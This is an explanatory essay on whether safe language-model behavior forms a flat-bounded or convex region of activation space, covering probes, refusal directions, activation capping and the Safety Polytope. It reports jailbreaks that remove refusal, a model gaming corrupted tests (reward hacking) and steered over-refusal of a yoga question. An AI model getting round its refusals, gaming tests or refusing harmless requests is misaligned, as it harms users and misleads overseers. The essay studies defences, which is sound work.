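# Is Safe Model Behavior a Convex or Linearly Separable Region of Activation Space?

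## What it would mean for safe behavior to be a region of activation space

Between taking in a request and producing an answer, a large language model computes many long vectors of numbers, called activations. Many safety methods work on these vectors directly. Some raise an alarm when an activation resembles those that harmful requests produce. Others change the activation while the model runs, so that the model refuses or answers differently. Many of these methods assume that the activations that go with safe behavior lie together in a simple region, either on one side of a flat boundary or inside a body with flat faces. Experiments can test this assumption only once it is stated precisely, and people use both "safe" and "linear" in several senses that are easy to confuse.

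### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes one activation, a vector h of d numbers. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, d is 4,096 and there are 32 layers, so a 50-token request produces 1,600 activations before the model starts its response. Each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

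The usual picture of how the layers connect comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer adds the outputs of two components to the activation it receives. An attention block brings in information from other token positions, and a small feed-forward network works on one position at a time. The running sum is called the residual stream.

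*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated technical note, explains why adding each block's output to the residual stream does not make the whole model nearly linear. If we add a vector v at layer 10, the sum at layer 11 still contains v, but the blocks of layer 11 also receive a different input. Their nonlinear functions and normalization steps turn that difference into a change in output that need not be proportional to v or point the same way. If a flat boundary divides safe from unsafe activations at layer 20, the layer-10 activations that end up on its safe side will therefore generally form a region with a curved edge. That edge will move with the rest of the prompt, because attention draws on the other tokens. So a safe set, meaning the set of activations that a method treats as safe, must be defined at a particular layer and token position.

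### Half-spaces, polytopes and cones

A half-space is a flat boundary and everything on one side of it. It contains every point h with w·h + b ≤ 0, where w·h means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. In two dimensions, x + y − 1 ≤ 0 describes the line through (1,0) and (0,1) and everything below it. With 4,096 axes, the boundary has 4,095 dimensions, and people still call it a plane. Choosing a half-space means choosing one direction, set by w, and one threshold, set by b.

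Two groups of points are linearly separable if a single flat boundary divides them without error. This is a property of the points and doesn't determine what happens in the gaps between them.

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Disks and triangles are convex, but a ring is not, since the segment between opposite points crosses the hole. A polytope is an intersection of half-spaces, and each of its flat boundaries is a facet. The unit square is a polytope with four facets: x ≥ 0, x ≤ 1, y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 1. Polytopes need not be bounded here, although geometry textbooks often require it. Enclosing a region of 4,096-dimensional space takes at least 4,097 facets, so a safety polytope with a few dozen facets is unbounded in thousands of independent directions.

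A cone is a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its points, such as the quadrant where x and y are both positive. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) use the narrowest kind, a single ray {αv : α > 0}, because the sign of v matters for their purposes but its length does not. For example, reversing the sign turns the step from "king" to "queen" into the step from "queen" to "king".

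A half-space is a polytope with one facet, and every polytope is convex. The other side of the plane is convex too, but adding a second, non-redundant facet makes the outside non-convex. A point lies outside the square if it breaks any of the four conditions, so the outside is a union of four half-spaces. The points (−1, ½) and (2, ½) are both outside, but their midpoint (½, ½) is the center of the square. So if the safe set is a polytope with several facets, the unsafe set is usually not convex, and the average of two unsafe activations can be safe.

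A plane can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap. So if the safe activations and the unsafe activations each form a convex set, and the two sets do not overlap, a single plane separates them. For two finite groups of points, a plane divides them without error if and only if their convex hulls (the smallest convex set containing each group) do not overlap.

Stretching, rotating or shearing the space preserves all these properties, because it keeps straight segments straight. It can change distances and angles, which training does not determine. Park and colleagues show that at the final layer, multiplying the vectors for output words by any invertible matrix and the vectors for contexts by its inverse transpose leaves the predictions exactly the same. Whether the safe set is convex does not depend on this choice of coordinates, but an activation's distance from the safe set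 does.

### What the label "safe" refers to

Fitting a boundary requires labeled examples, and the labels can record whether the request is harmful, whether the model will refuse it, or whether the output does harm. These labels can disagree. A model may refuse a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer process, which is called over-refusal. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) gets the model to answer a harmful request, but the answer may be gibberish that hurts nobody. A harmless question about a medicine can also lead the model to give a wrong dose that hurts someone.

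Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, found that models encode a request's harmfulness and the coming refusal at different token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations for harmful prompts that the model answered were near those for harmful prompts that it refused. At the tokens that the chat format adds after the instruction, they were near those for harmless prompts that it answered. The clusters therefore reflected different meanings of "safe" depending on the token position.

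Zhao and colleagues then tested the difference by steering, which means changing a model's activations as it runs to change its behavior. They asked a model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a prompt about making a cake could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction, which makes a model decline ordinary requests, left it at "No". In Llama 2 the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. That number depends on the choice of coordinates, so the steering result is better evidence. They also point out that people had often used the refusal direction as though it measured harmfulness. *HARC* (2026), which presents a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions, also starts from the finding that they are separable.

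Neither label is enough to tell whether the output does harm. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses one safe-or-unsafe label for a whole sequence of tokens. Such labels may come from human judgments about ethics, toxicity or privacy, or from whether an attack succeeded. A boundary fitted to one of these labels may not work for another, so any claim that it does needs its own test.

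### Reading, steering and enforcing

Three claims about safety and activations are often made together. The first is that a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations, can predict the safety label. The second is that changing activations changes how safe the behavior is. The third and most ambitious is that constraining activations to some set keeps behavior safe.

Being able to read a feature from a model's activations does not imply being able to steer the model with it. A probe picks up whatever correlates with the label in its training data. Park and colleagues give the example that if the French text in a collection is mostly about men, a probe for French could partly become a probe for gender. Even a feature that a probe reads perfectly may have no effect on what the model does next. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026)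 want researchers in this area to specify whether each claim concerns the formation of a representation, which probes can show, or its use, which requires an intervention to show.

Enforcing a safe region also requires changing activations that fall outside it. Chen and colleagues compute features f from the activation at the latest token and test whether f satisfies a list of linear inequalities, one per facet. If it does, they leave the activation alone. If not, they look for the smallest change to the activation that makes every inequality hold, measured by the sum of the absolute changes to its coordinates, and apply it before the model generates the next token. In practice, they approximate this change with a few optimization steps.

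For the set to guarantee safety, every activation in it must lead to safe behavior, including activations that no ordinary prompt produces but an attacker might search for. A probe only has to classify the activations in its tests correctly. Steering has an intermediate requirement, because the model must behave as intended in the states that steering produces, which may never arise from text.

### Why a perfect split of the training data proves little

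Papers on probes often report that a plane separates harmful from harmless training prompts without a single error. In a space this large, that is close to automatic. Take n points in d dimensions and give each a target yᵢ, −1 for safe and +1 for unsafe. A plane that hits every target must solve

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n.

There are n equations and d + 1 unknowns, which are the d entries of w and b. For n up to d + 1, the points are in general position if none lies in the affine span of the others. The equations are then independent and have a solution for any targets. With 200 prompts in general position and 4,096 dimensions, a perfect separating plane exists for every one of the 2²⁰⁰ possible labellings, including the true labels and labels assigned by coin toss. Past 4,097 points, some labellings have no such plane, but the fraction that do falls gradually, and at 8,194 points in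 general position it is still exactly half.

In *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, Quigley (2026) tested 76 properties that people ascribe to everyday things, such as being a musical instrument, on two well-known sets of 300-dimensional word vectors, GloVe and word2vec. For every property, in both sets, a plane separated the words with the property from those without it, across about 530 words. This was still true for all 76 properties when Quigley replaced the word vectors with random numbers. The counting guarantee doesn't cover this many words, but most of the properties apply to few of them, and a small group is easy to separate from the rest.

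Separability became informative when there were far more points than dimensions. Among 6,271 nouns, a plane separated 159 of 171 categories from the rest with GloVe vectors, but only 87 with random vectors.

On the smaller set, Quigley told meaning from noise with held-out tests, fitting the boundary on some words and scoring it on others. The median AUROC was about 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a random word with the property scores above a random word without it, so 0.5 is chance. But when Quigley used the same vectors to predict the actual truth values, 1 or 0, the median error was 0.85 with GloVe and 0.89 with word2vec, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. So vectors can rank words well and still predict their truth values poorly. For safety, the lesson is to disregard training accuracy and ask which prompts the researchers held out and how much those differed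 from the training prompts.

### Who owns the record

Sometimes no plane separates safe activations from unsafe ones, however many dimensions there are. Suppose an assistant may disclose a record only to its owner, and there are two people, 0 and 1.

| Requester r | Owner o | Disclosure | Match m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | safe | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | safe | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | unsafe | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | unsafe | 0 |

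Linear separation would require a score s(r, o) = w₁r + w₂o + b that is at most 0 in the safe cases and above 0 in the unsafe ones. The two safe scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the two unsafe scores. That sum would have to be both at most 0 and above 0, so no such score exists. Geometrically, the safe points (0,0) and (1,1) have the same midpoint, (½, ½), as the unsafe points (0,1) and (1,0), so the two convex hulls intersect.

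The counting argument requires points in general position, so it does not guarantee that four points in 4,096 dimensions can be separated. If the model builds its activation by adding one vector for the requester and another for the owner, the four cases form a parallelogram, whose corners all lie in one plane and are therefore not in general position. Quigley derives that the four combinations of two yes-or-no facts must also form a parallelogram in the smallest space that lets both facts be read off exactly.

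A polytope, however, can separate the safe points from the unsafe ones. The strip −½ ≤ r − o ≤ ½ has two facets, contains both safe points and excludes both unsafe ones. A polytope can do the same for any rule over yes-or-no facts. Each combination of facts is a corner of a cube, and one plane can cut off a single corner, so a polytope can exclude the forbidden combinations one by one. For some rules, though, the number of facets required doubles with each added fact.

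The model can also make the cases linearly separable by computing, in an earlier layer, whether the requester and owner are the same person and storing the result m along its own direction. The plane m = ½ then separates the cases perfectly. Computing m requires a nonlinear step because m = 1 − r − o + 2ro contains a product, but the model's layers can perform such steps.

A small transformer trained on moves of the board game Othello seems to do this. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99 percent. A stone is "mine" when its color matches that of the player to move, so the model had computed whether the colors matched and stored the result.

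Suppose instead that providing attack material is unsafe unless the requester has authorization. Let a be 1 for a request for attack material and z be 1 for an authorized requester. The score a − z − ½ is positive when a = 1 and z = 0 and negative in the other three cases, so one plane separates the unsafe case from the safe ones. This rule depends on context as much as the record rule does, but authorization only ever pushes toward safe. In the record rule, being person 1 makes disclosure safe for one record and unsafe for the other. No weighted sum can represent that, because it gives each fact a single weight, which can't be both positive and negative. Context dependence alone therefore does not imply a curved boundary, though people who argue for curvature sometimes write as if it did.

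### The linear representation hypothesis

Most hopes for a flat boundary come from a broader conjecture, which Park and colleagues informally describe as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in their activation space. They distinguish three things this could mean. All word pairs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", might differ along a common direction; a linear probe might measure the concept; or adding a vector might change the concept without changing others. They prove that a suitable choice of inner product unifies these senses, but Lee and colleagues note that the proofs cover only the final layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

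The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a counterexample rules out only one feature. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

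The hypothesis could hold even if safe behavior is not linearly separable. In the record example, the model could represent the requester as one direction and the owner as another, yet no plane would separate safe disclosures from unsafe ones. The hypothesis helps only if the model also stores a feature for safety itself, or for whether the requester matches the owner. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

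That paper studies superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like slight activity in others, and this interference can disturb a boundary that would be clean if each feature had its own dimension.

### Four views

On the single-plane view, the safe set is a half-space, defined by one direction and one threshold. On the polytope view, a safe activation must satisfy several such constraints at once, so the safe set is still convex but the unsafe set is not. People who think the boundary is curved agree that there is a safe region at a given layer and token position, but expect planes to describe it badly. The remaining view is that there is no fixed region, because whether an activation leads to harm depends on things it does not contain, such as the rest of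 the conversation or what someone does with the answer.

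## The view that one direction and a threshold are enough

The single-plane view is the easiest to put into practice. In a 4,096-dimensional space, 4,097 numbers specify a half-space, and checking an activation against it takes one multiplication per coordinate and a sum. A few hundred labeled examples are often enough to fit one. Causal evidence also supports the view. Researchers have found single directions that track refusal, honesty and a model's tendency to stay in its role as an assistant, and moving activations along these directions changes the corresponding behavior.

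### Finding a direction and a threshold

The simplest method collects activations for harmful and harmless prompts at one layer and token position, averages each group and subtracts:

r = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the mean activation for harmful prompts, μ₀ is the mean for harmless ones, and r is the difference-in-means direction. Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector r̂. The projection r̂·h is a single number that measures how far an activation h lies along this direction. A classifier with threshold t labels h unsafe when r̂·h > t. A natural choice for t is halfway between the projections of the two means. In the notation for half-spaces, w = r̂ and b = −t.

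A logistic probe learns w and b together. It models the probability of the unsafe label as

P(unsafe | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and training looks for the w and b that make the observed labels most likely. The probability passes ½ exactly where w·h + b = 0, so the boundary is a plane. Dividing by the length of w turns it into a threshold of −b/‖w‖ on the projection.

Linear discriminant analysis, which dates from the 1930s, also accounts for how each group spreads around its mean. Its direction is S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where S is the within-group covariance matrix. Suppose the harmless mean μ₀ is (0, 0) and the harmful mean μ₁ is (2, 0). Both groups are normally distributed, with variance 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.8 between the coordinates. Difference-in-means uses only the first coordinate, and with the threshold at 1 it misclassifies about 16 percent of points.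 Discriminant analysis uses the direction (1, −0.8), which subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first. This removes noise, because a high second coordinate suggests that the first is high for reasons unrelated to harm, and the error falls to about 5 percent.

The best direction for reading is not always the best one for steering. In this example, adding (2, 0) moves the harmless mean onto the harmful one, but moving along (1, −0.8) soon leads to a region where neither group has many points. The two directions can also be nearly the same. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained logistic probes for honesty and compassion and found that the probes' weights pointed almost the same way as the difference in means at every layer. To make a steering vector, they scaled the probe's unit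 direction by the distance between the two groups' average projections, so adding the vector once shifts an activation by that distance.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the modern form of the single-plane view in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer, for each token position that the chat format adds after the instruction. Each difference was a candidate direction. On a separate set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, they looked for the candidate that most affected refusal when they removed or added it and that otherwise changed the model least.

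Arditi and colleagues then tested the chosen direction on new prompts. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When they suppressed the direction, refusals fell and the models produced unsafe answers. When they added it while the models read 100 harmless requests, the models refused those too. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, one version of Google's Gemma replied that the information could be dangerous.

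Removing the direction barely changed the models' other abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score of the largest model in each family changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because that test includes questions on misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

This is causal evidence, unlike a probe's accuracy. Adding r moves the average harmless activation to where the average harmful one was, and the model then refuses a question about yoga as it would a dangerous one. A text-based attack also appeared to work through this direction, though the test covered only one string on one model, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. The string, which was optimized to defeat refusal, brought the harmful prompts' activations close to the harmless ones along r, while random strings of the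 same length did not.

Arditi and colleagues describe their result as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how to find such directions. They selected each direction for its effect on refusal, so other directions may have similar effects, and *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) treats a single direction as too narrow an account of safety behavior. Arditi and colleagues also don't know whether their direction represents refusal, harm or danger, which matters because Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The Arditi experiments show that position along r affects refusal, but they didn't involve a threshold and don't show that refusal begins at the same position for every prompt.

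### Why the reference point matters

Erasing a direction sets every activation's projection on it to zero. This makes sense if a projection of zero means the behavior is absent, but training doesn't guarantee that. Suppose harmless prompts have an average projection of 10 and harmful prompts an average of 14. Setting the projection to 0 moves a harmful prompt's activation 10 units past the harmless average, which is two and a half times the gap between the groups. The model may never have produced an activation there.

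Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, correct for this by measuring position from a reference point h₀:

α(h) = r·(h − h₀) / ‖r‖²

They take h₀ to be the mean activation for prompts the model answers, and r to be the refused mean minus the answered mean. Then α is 0 at the answered mean and 1 at the refused mean. In the numerical example, a projection of zero corresponds to α = −2.5. The function is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, and earlier methods had left out the constant.

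Their affine edit moves each activation along r until α reaches a chosen value, so harmful and harmless prompts end at the same position along r. Plain addition moves every activation by the same amount, so harmful prompts, which start further along r, also end further along it.

The difference was largest in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network. Setting the projection to zero made it output strings of digits and word fragments, while the affine edit left its text coherent. Across ten models, refusal also followed the chosen setting more closely with the affine edit than with plain addition.

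This partly supports the single-plane view, since a half-space needs a threshold b as well as a direction. It also provides a test that the view does not fully pass. If refusal depended only on position along r, the model would refuse harmful and harmless prompts equally often once the edit had given them the same α. In Llama 3 8B, the two refusal rates matched almost exactly at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, but less closely in between. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their direction may be slightly wrong or that the edit may leave some information about refusal in place. A curved boundary would also produce this pattern.

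### Choosing a layer and filtering prompts

In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (2026), Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues aimed to find the layer where a plane best separates safe from unsafe prompts and to use that plane as a filter. They tested four small text generators, with up to 3 billion parameters, and four encoders, which turn text into vectors but don't generate text. For most tasks, they fitted a discriminant direction at every layer on 500 prompts, half of them unsafe, and chose the layer with the highest AUROC on another 100. They then trained a linear classifier at that layer. Where they compared the chosen layer with all the others, it came within 0.015 AUROC of the best.

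They report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe prompts caught. A perfect score is 1. The table compares the probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with the best of the safety filters they tested.

| Task | Probe | Best dedicated filter |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.990 | 0.875 |
| Law | 0.979 | 0.801 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.957 | 0.879 |
| Social media messaging | 0.794 | 0.699 |
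| Prompt injection (hidden instructions) | 0.874 | 0.683 |
| Implicit hate speech | 0.744 | 0.668 |

The probes did best in every comparison, but each was trained on prompts of the kind it was tested on, an advantage that a general-purpose filter lacks. The hate-speech score is also less impressive than it looks, because a filter that flags everything scores 0.667 on a test set that is half unsafe. Ermellino and colleagues conclude that a single direction only partly captures subtle, context-dependent harm.

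The "single direction" in the paper's title means one direction per task. The paper fitted a new direction for each domain and for each of 16 languages, so its results are compatible with dozens of different planes. An assistant that had to satisfy all these probes at once would have a safe set with many facets.

To argue that their directions are causal as well as predictive, they subtracted a multiple of the probe's unit direction ŵ from activations that the probe had correctly flagged, then ran the same probe again. Nearly all the labels flipped to safe, while subtracting a random direction changed almost none. Algebra guarantees this result. With f(h) = w·h + b,

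f(h − αŵ) = f(h) − α‖w‖,

which falls below zero for any h once α is large enough. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically changes the score by about one sixty-fourth as much. The experiment shows how far the flagged activations lie from the plane. It does not show that the model behaves differently, because the measured outcome is the probe's label and not the model's output. The study therefore supports reading safety from activations, and blocking prompts on that basis, but not steering.

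### Capping activations on the Assistant Axis

Activation capping keeps activations in a half-space while the model runs. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Assistant Axis* to stop models from drifting into harmful characters. They had three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation of the model's default persona minus the mean of the role-playing activations. Steering toward the Assistant end made models less likely to comply with jailbreaks that assign them a harmful character.

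Position on the axis also predicts some harm without any steering. Lu and colleagues assigned Qwen 3 32B a role in the first turn of a conversation and made a harmful request in the second. The model complied more often when the first turn had moved it further from the Assistant end, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the "demon" role led to more harmful responses than the "angel" role, although the two lay at similar distances from the Assistant. Distance along the axis measures how far the model has moved from its default character, which makes harm more likely but does not alone determine whether it occurs.

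Capping sets a minimum projection τ on the axis. With the axis scaled to a unit vector v, the update at one layer is

h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0).

If τ = 10 and the activation has a projection of 7, the minimum is −3, so the update adds 3v and raises the projection to 10. If the projection is already 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The result always satisfies v·h ≥ τ, which is the half-space w·h + b ≤ 0 with w = −v and b = τ. The update moves h to the nearest point of this half-space in Euclidean distance.

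To choose τ, Lu and colleagues recorded projections from 912,000 samples in which models acted as the Assistant or as other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between reducing harmful responses and preserving ability. The 25th percentile is near the average projection of ordinary Assistant responses, so some ordinary responses must fall below τ and receive a small push. Yet Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, describes the method as intervening only when activations leave their normal range.

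Capping had useful effects only when applied at several layers at once, probably because later blocks add to the residual stream and can push the projection back down after a single correction. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, with a separate axis and threshold for each layer. In Qwen, the method thus enforces eight half-spaces, one in each layer's activation space.

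With these settings, harmful responses to 1,100 character-based jailbreak prompts fell by nearly 60 percent, though Anthropic's summary says about 50 percent. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some rose slightly. The researchers tried many settings on these tests and picked the best, so the results may be slightly overstated. Capping along the main axis of variation among the roles, which points in a similar direction, reduced harmful responses less.

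These jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time on uncapped models, so cutting a rate in that range by 60 percent would leave 26 to 35 percent. Every capped activation satisfied the constraint by construction, yet many responses were still harmful, so the half-spaces contain unsafe activations. These results are good evidence that restricting one projection reduces harm but does not guarantee safety.

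The threshold also depends on the language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the axis in 31 languages for Qwen 3 32B. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, compared with 0.969 between two separate English runs. When they projected each language's default state onto the English axis, only English lay above the English cap. In the other 30 languages, the cap would push even the model's ordinary state toward the English Assistant, most strongly in languages with little text online. Yoo and colleagues did not measure how this push affects the answers. In their steering tests, the choice of axis mattered less than the cosines might suggest. Steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful assistance than steering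 along the English one.

### Whether the threshold earns its place

Herbster and colleagues tested whether steering works better with a threshold that leaves activations on the safe side unchanged. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B to hide its own mistakes from users, then steered it toward honesty. One method added the same vector to every token's activation. Two others used the probe's boundary as a threshold and changed only activations on the dishonest side, moving them either to a fixed target or toward their mirror image across the boundary. All three methods made the model much more honest, but with the threshold methods it kept more of its general abilities and repeated itself less in long conversations.

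The advantage did not appear everywhere. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task. Qwen3.5-27B cheated on 27 percent of programming problems whose corrupted tests an honest solution could not pass. Capping the projection of its activations onto a "hacking" direction cut this rate to 3 percent or less without a significant loss of ability on ordinary problems. But adding an optimized vector to the activations at every reasoning token cut the rate to zero and raised the share of ordinary problems solved from 75 to 82 percent. Written instructions against cheating, used alone, cut the cheating rate to 2 percent.

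Meek and colleagues applied the same directions to written questions outside programming, and cheating fell there too. But they had to choose new thresholds because the activations had shifted.

### Control without a flat boundary

Supporters of the single-plane view can accept most of these limits. They claim that, for a given model, layer and behavior, one direction often gives useful control, and a threshold on it makes a safeguard that takes little compute. This doesn't require all safe states to lie on one side of a plane. Lu and colleagues themselves call it "likely flawed" to assume that the Assistant persona corresponds to a linear direction, and they expect the model to store parts of it nonlinearly or in its weights.

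Steering along one direction can control safety even when the boundary is not flat, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose a state (x, y) is unsafe when x > y² and safe otherwise, so the boundary is a parabola. From any starting point, steering far enough to the right along x makes the state unsafe, and steering far enough to the left makes it safe. But no straight line separates safe states from unsafe ones, because (1, 2) and (1, −2) are safe while their midpoint (1, 0) is unsafe. An experiment that only pushed points left and right would not reveal the curve. Finding it would require checking whether the switch happens at the same x for different values of y.

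A half-space also extends without limit, but steering a model too far degrades its abilities. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested seven behaviors in four models and found that the usable range depended on the behavior, direction, layer and model, and on how much loss of ability one accepts. States far along a "safe" direction may therefore be useless, even if harmless. Capping largely avoids this problem because it moves activations only as far as the boundary.

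A conservative flat boundary can be useful even when the true boundary is curved. In the parabola example, every point with x ≤ 0 is safe, so a cap at zero would guarantee safety but also exclude some safe points, such as (1, 2). A developer might accept this if the excluded states were rarely needed. The caps on the Assistant Axis do not guarantee safety, since harmful responses remained inside them, and the stricter caps at the 50th and 75th percentiles gave a worse balance between safety and ability.

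## The view that safe states fill a convex polytope

An assistant can go wrong in unrelated ways, such as leaking someone's address or helping to build a weapon, and a single direction with one threshold would have to detect them all. On the polytope view, each kind of harm has its own flat boundary, and an activation is safe only if it lies on the safe side of every boundary. Chen and colleagues built the best-developed version, the Safety Polytope (SaP), presented at ICML 2025. SaP fits a few dozen half-spaces to labeled texts and moves activations that fall outside the polytope back toward it. Unlike the single-plane view, it also comes with a theoretical argument for why safe states should form a convex set.

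### Budgets for expected cost

The argument starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent at each step is in a state s, takes an action a and moves to a new state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over next tokens.

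A constrained Markov decision process adds costs. Each cost cⱼ gives a number to every state and action, and each has a budget ξⱼ. A policy is safe if its expected total cost stays within every budget:

Jⱼ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ cⱼ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξⱼ for every j.

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. One cost might measure privacy violations and another violence. E is the average over all the ways the policy's behavior could turn out.

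Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, studied how to learn such constraints from examples of safe behavior. Two of the five researchers later worked on SaP. Their main illustration is driving. Drivers have different destinations and tastes, but they share limits such as keeping a distance from other cars. The method knows neither what each driver wants nor what the costs are. It does assume that every cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, position and whether the car has crashed, so that cⱼ(s, a) = φⱼ·f(s, a). A policy's expected cost then depends only on its feature expectations, f(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ)]:

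Jⱼ(π) = φⱼ·f(π).

Each budget therefore limits feature expectations to a half-space, and the safe policies fill a polytope. If π₁ and π₂ are both safe and a third policy has feature expectations λf(π₁) + (1 − λ)f(π₂), with λ between 0 and 1, then its cost is λJⱼ(π₁) + (1 − λ)Jⱼ(π₂). This cannot exceed ξⱼ because neither Jⱼ(π₁) nor Jⱼ(π₂) does. For example, if one driving style has a cost of 2 and another has a cost of 4, a driver who flips a coin each morning to choose between them has an expected cost of 3, which is within a budget of 4.

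Lindner and colleagues build the convex hull of the feature expectations from a set of safe demonstrations. Every policy inside the hull is safe, including policies that no demonstrator used, and no larger set has this guarantee without further assumptions. In a driving simulator, the method learned constraints from left and right turns at an intersection and applied them to a car that had to go straight. Every policy the optimizer found inside the hull was safe. When it found no policy there, the car stood still in front of the intersection.

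Lindner and colleagues also work out which policies are certainly unsafe. If each demonstration was the best safe policy for its driver's goals, any policy that serves those goals better must break a constraint. At each corner of the hull, these policies form a convex cone pointing outward. The demonstrations don't determine whether policies between the hull and the cones are safe.

SaP has no such zone. It needs both safe and unsafe examples, and places flat boundaries somewhere between them. The hull guarantees safety because it contains only mixtures of policies known to be safe, but a boundary fitted between two groups of examples provides no comparable guarantee for the states in the gap. Using a convex hull is hardly practical for activations, because in thousands of dimensions it has far too many facets to compute, and nearly every new activation would fall outside it.

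### From average behavior to a single text

The theorem concerns f(π), an average over everything a policy does, whereas SaP constrains features of a single activation, which the model computed from one text at one token position. A policy's average can stay within every budget even when each action it takes exceeds one. An example in the appendix of Lindner and colleagues shows this, though they use it for another purpose. An agent has one state and two actions. One action uses 1 unit of the first budget and none of the second, and the other does the reverse. Each budget is ½ unit, so the only safe policy is to choose between the actions by flipping a fair coin, which uses ½ unit of each budget on average.

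If we take the two costs as the features, the coin-flip policy is at (½, ½), a corner of the region x ≤ ½, y ≤ ½. But the two actions it chooses between are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), both outside the region. Applying the same polytope to single actions would therefore forbid both, even though the only safe policy is to choose between them by coin flip.

The opposite mismatch is more worrying for safety. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call it "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If two responses have costs of −10 and 5, their average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. They then took a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer,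 but training that penalized each unsafe response separately reduced the number of unsafe responses.

SaP does not allow this kind of compensation when it runs, because it checks each activation separately. But the theorem does not justify SaP, because although a mixture of two safe policies is safe, a point between two safe activations may not be.

We could close the gap more directly by assuming that the cost of a single text is itself a weighted sum of features computed from the activation. Each budget then defines a half-space for single texts too, so the safe set is by definition a polytope in the space of those features. This argument doesn't need the result about mixtures, but it depends on whether harm really is a weighted sum of such features.

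Chen and colleagues defend this step with the linear representation hypothesis. If models represent high-level concepts as directions, a weighted sum of features could plausibly track a cost. They also interpret the label "safe" as meaning that the expected cost is within budget. This interpretation is fairly reasonable because the model could still continue in many ways halfway through an answer, so its current state does have an expected cost. The label of one finished text is a noisy sample of that expected cost, and fitting a boundary to many texts averages out some of the noise. But this works only if the training texts resemble what the model itself would write.

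The linearity is harder to defend. In the example of a record that only its owner may see, no weighted sum of the requester r and the owner o measures the harm. Two facets cover this case by limiting r − o and o − r, but neither difference is a harm that anyone would set a budget for. A polytope can therefore fit the data well even when the explanation in terms of costs and budgets is wrong, so a good fit is only weak evidence for that explanation.

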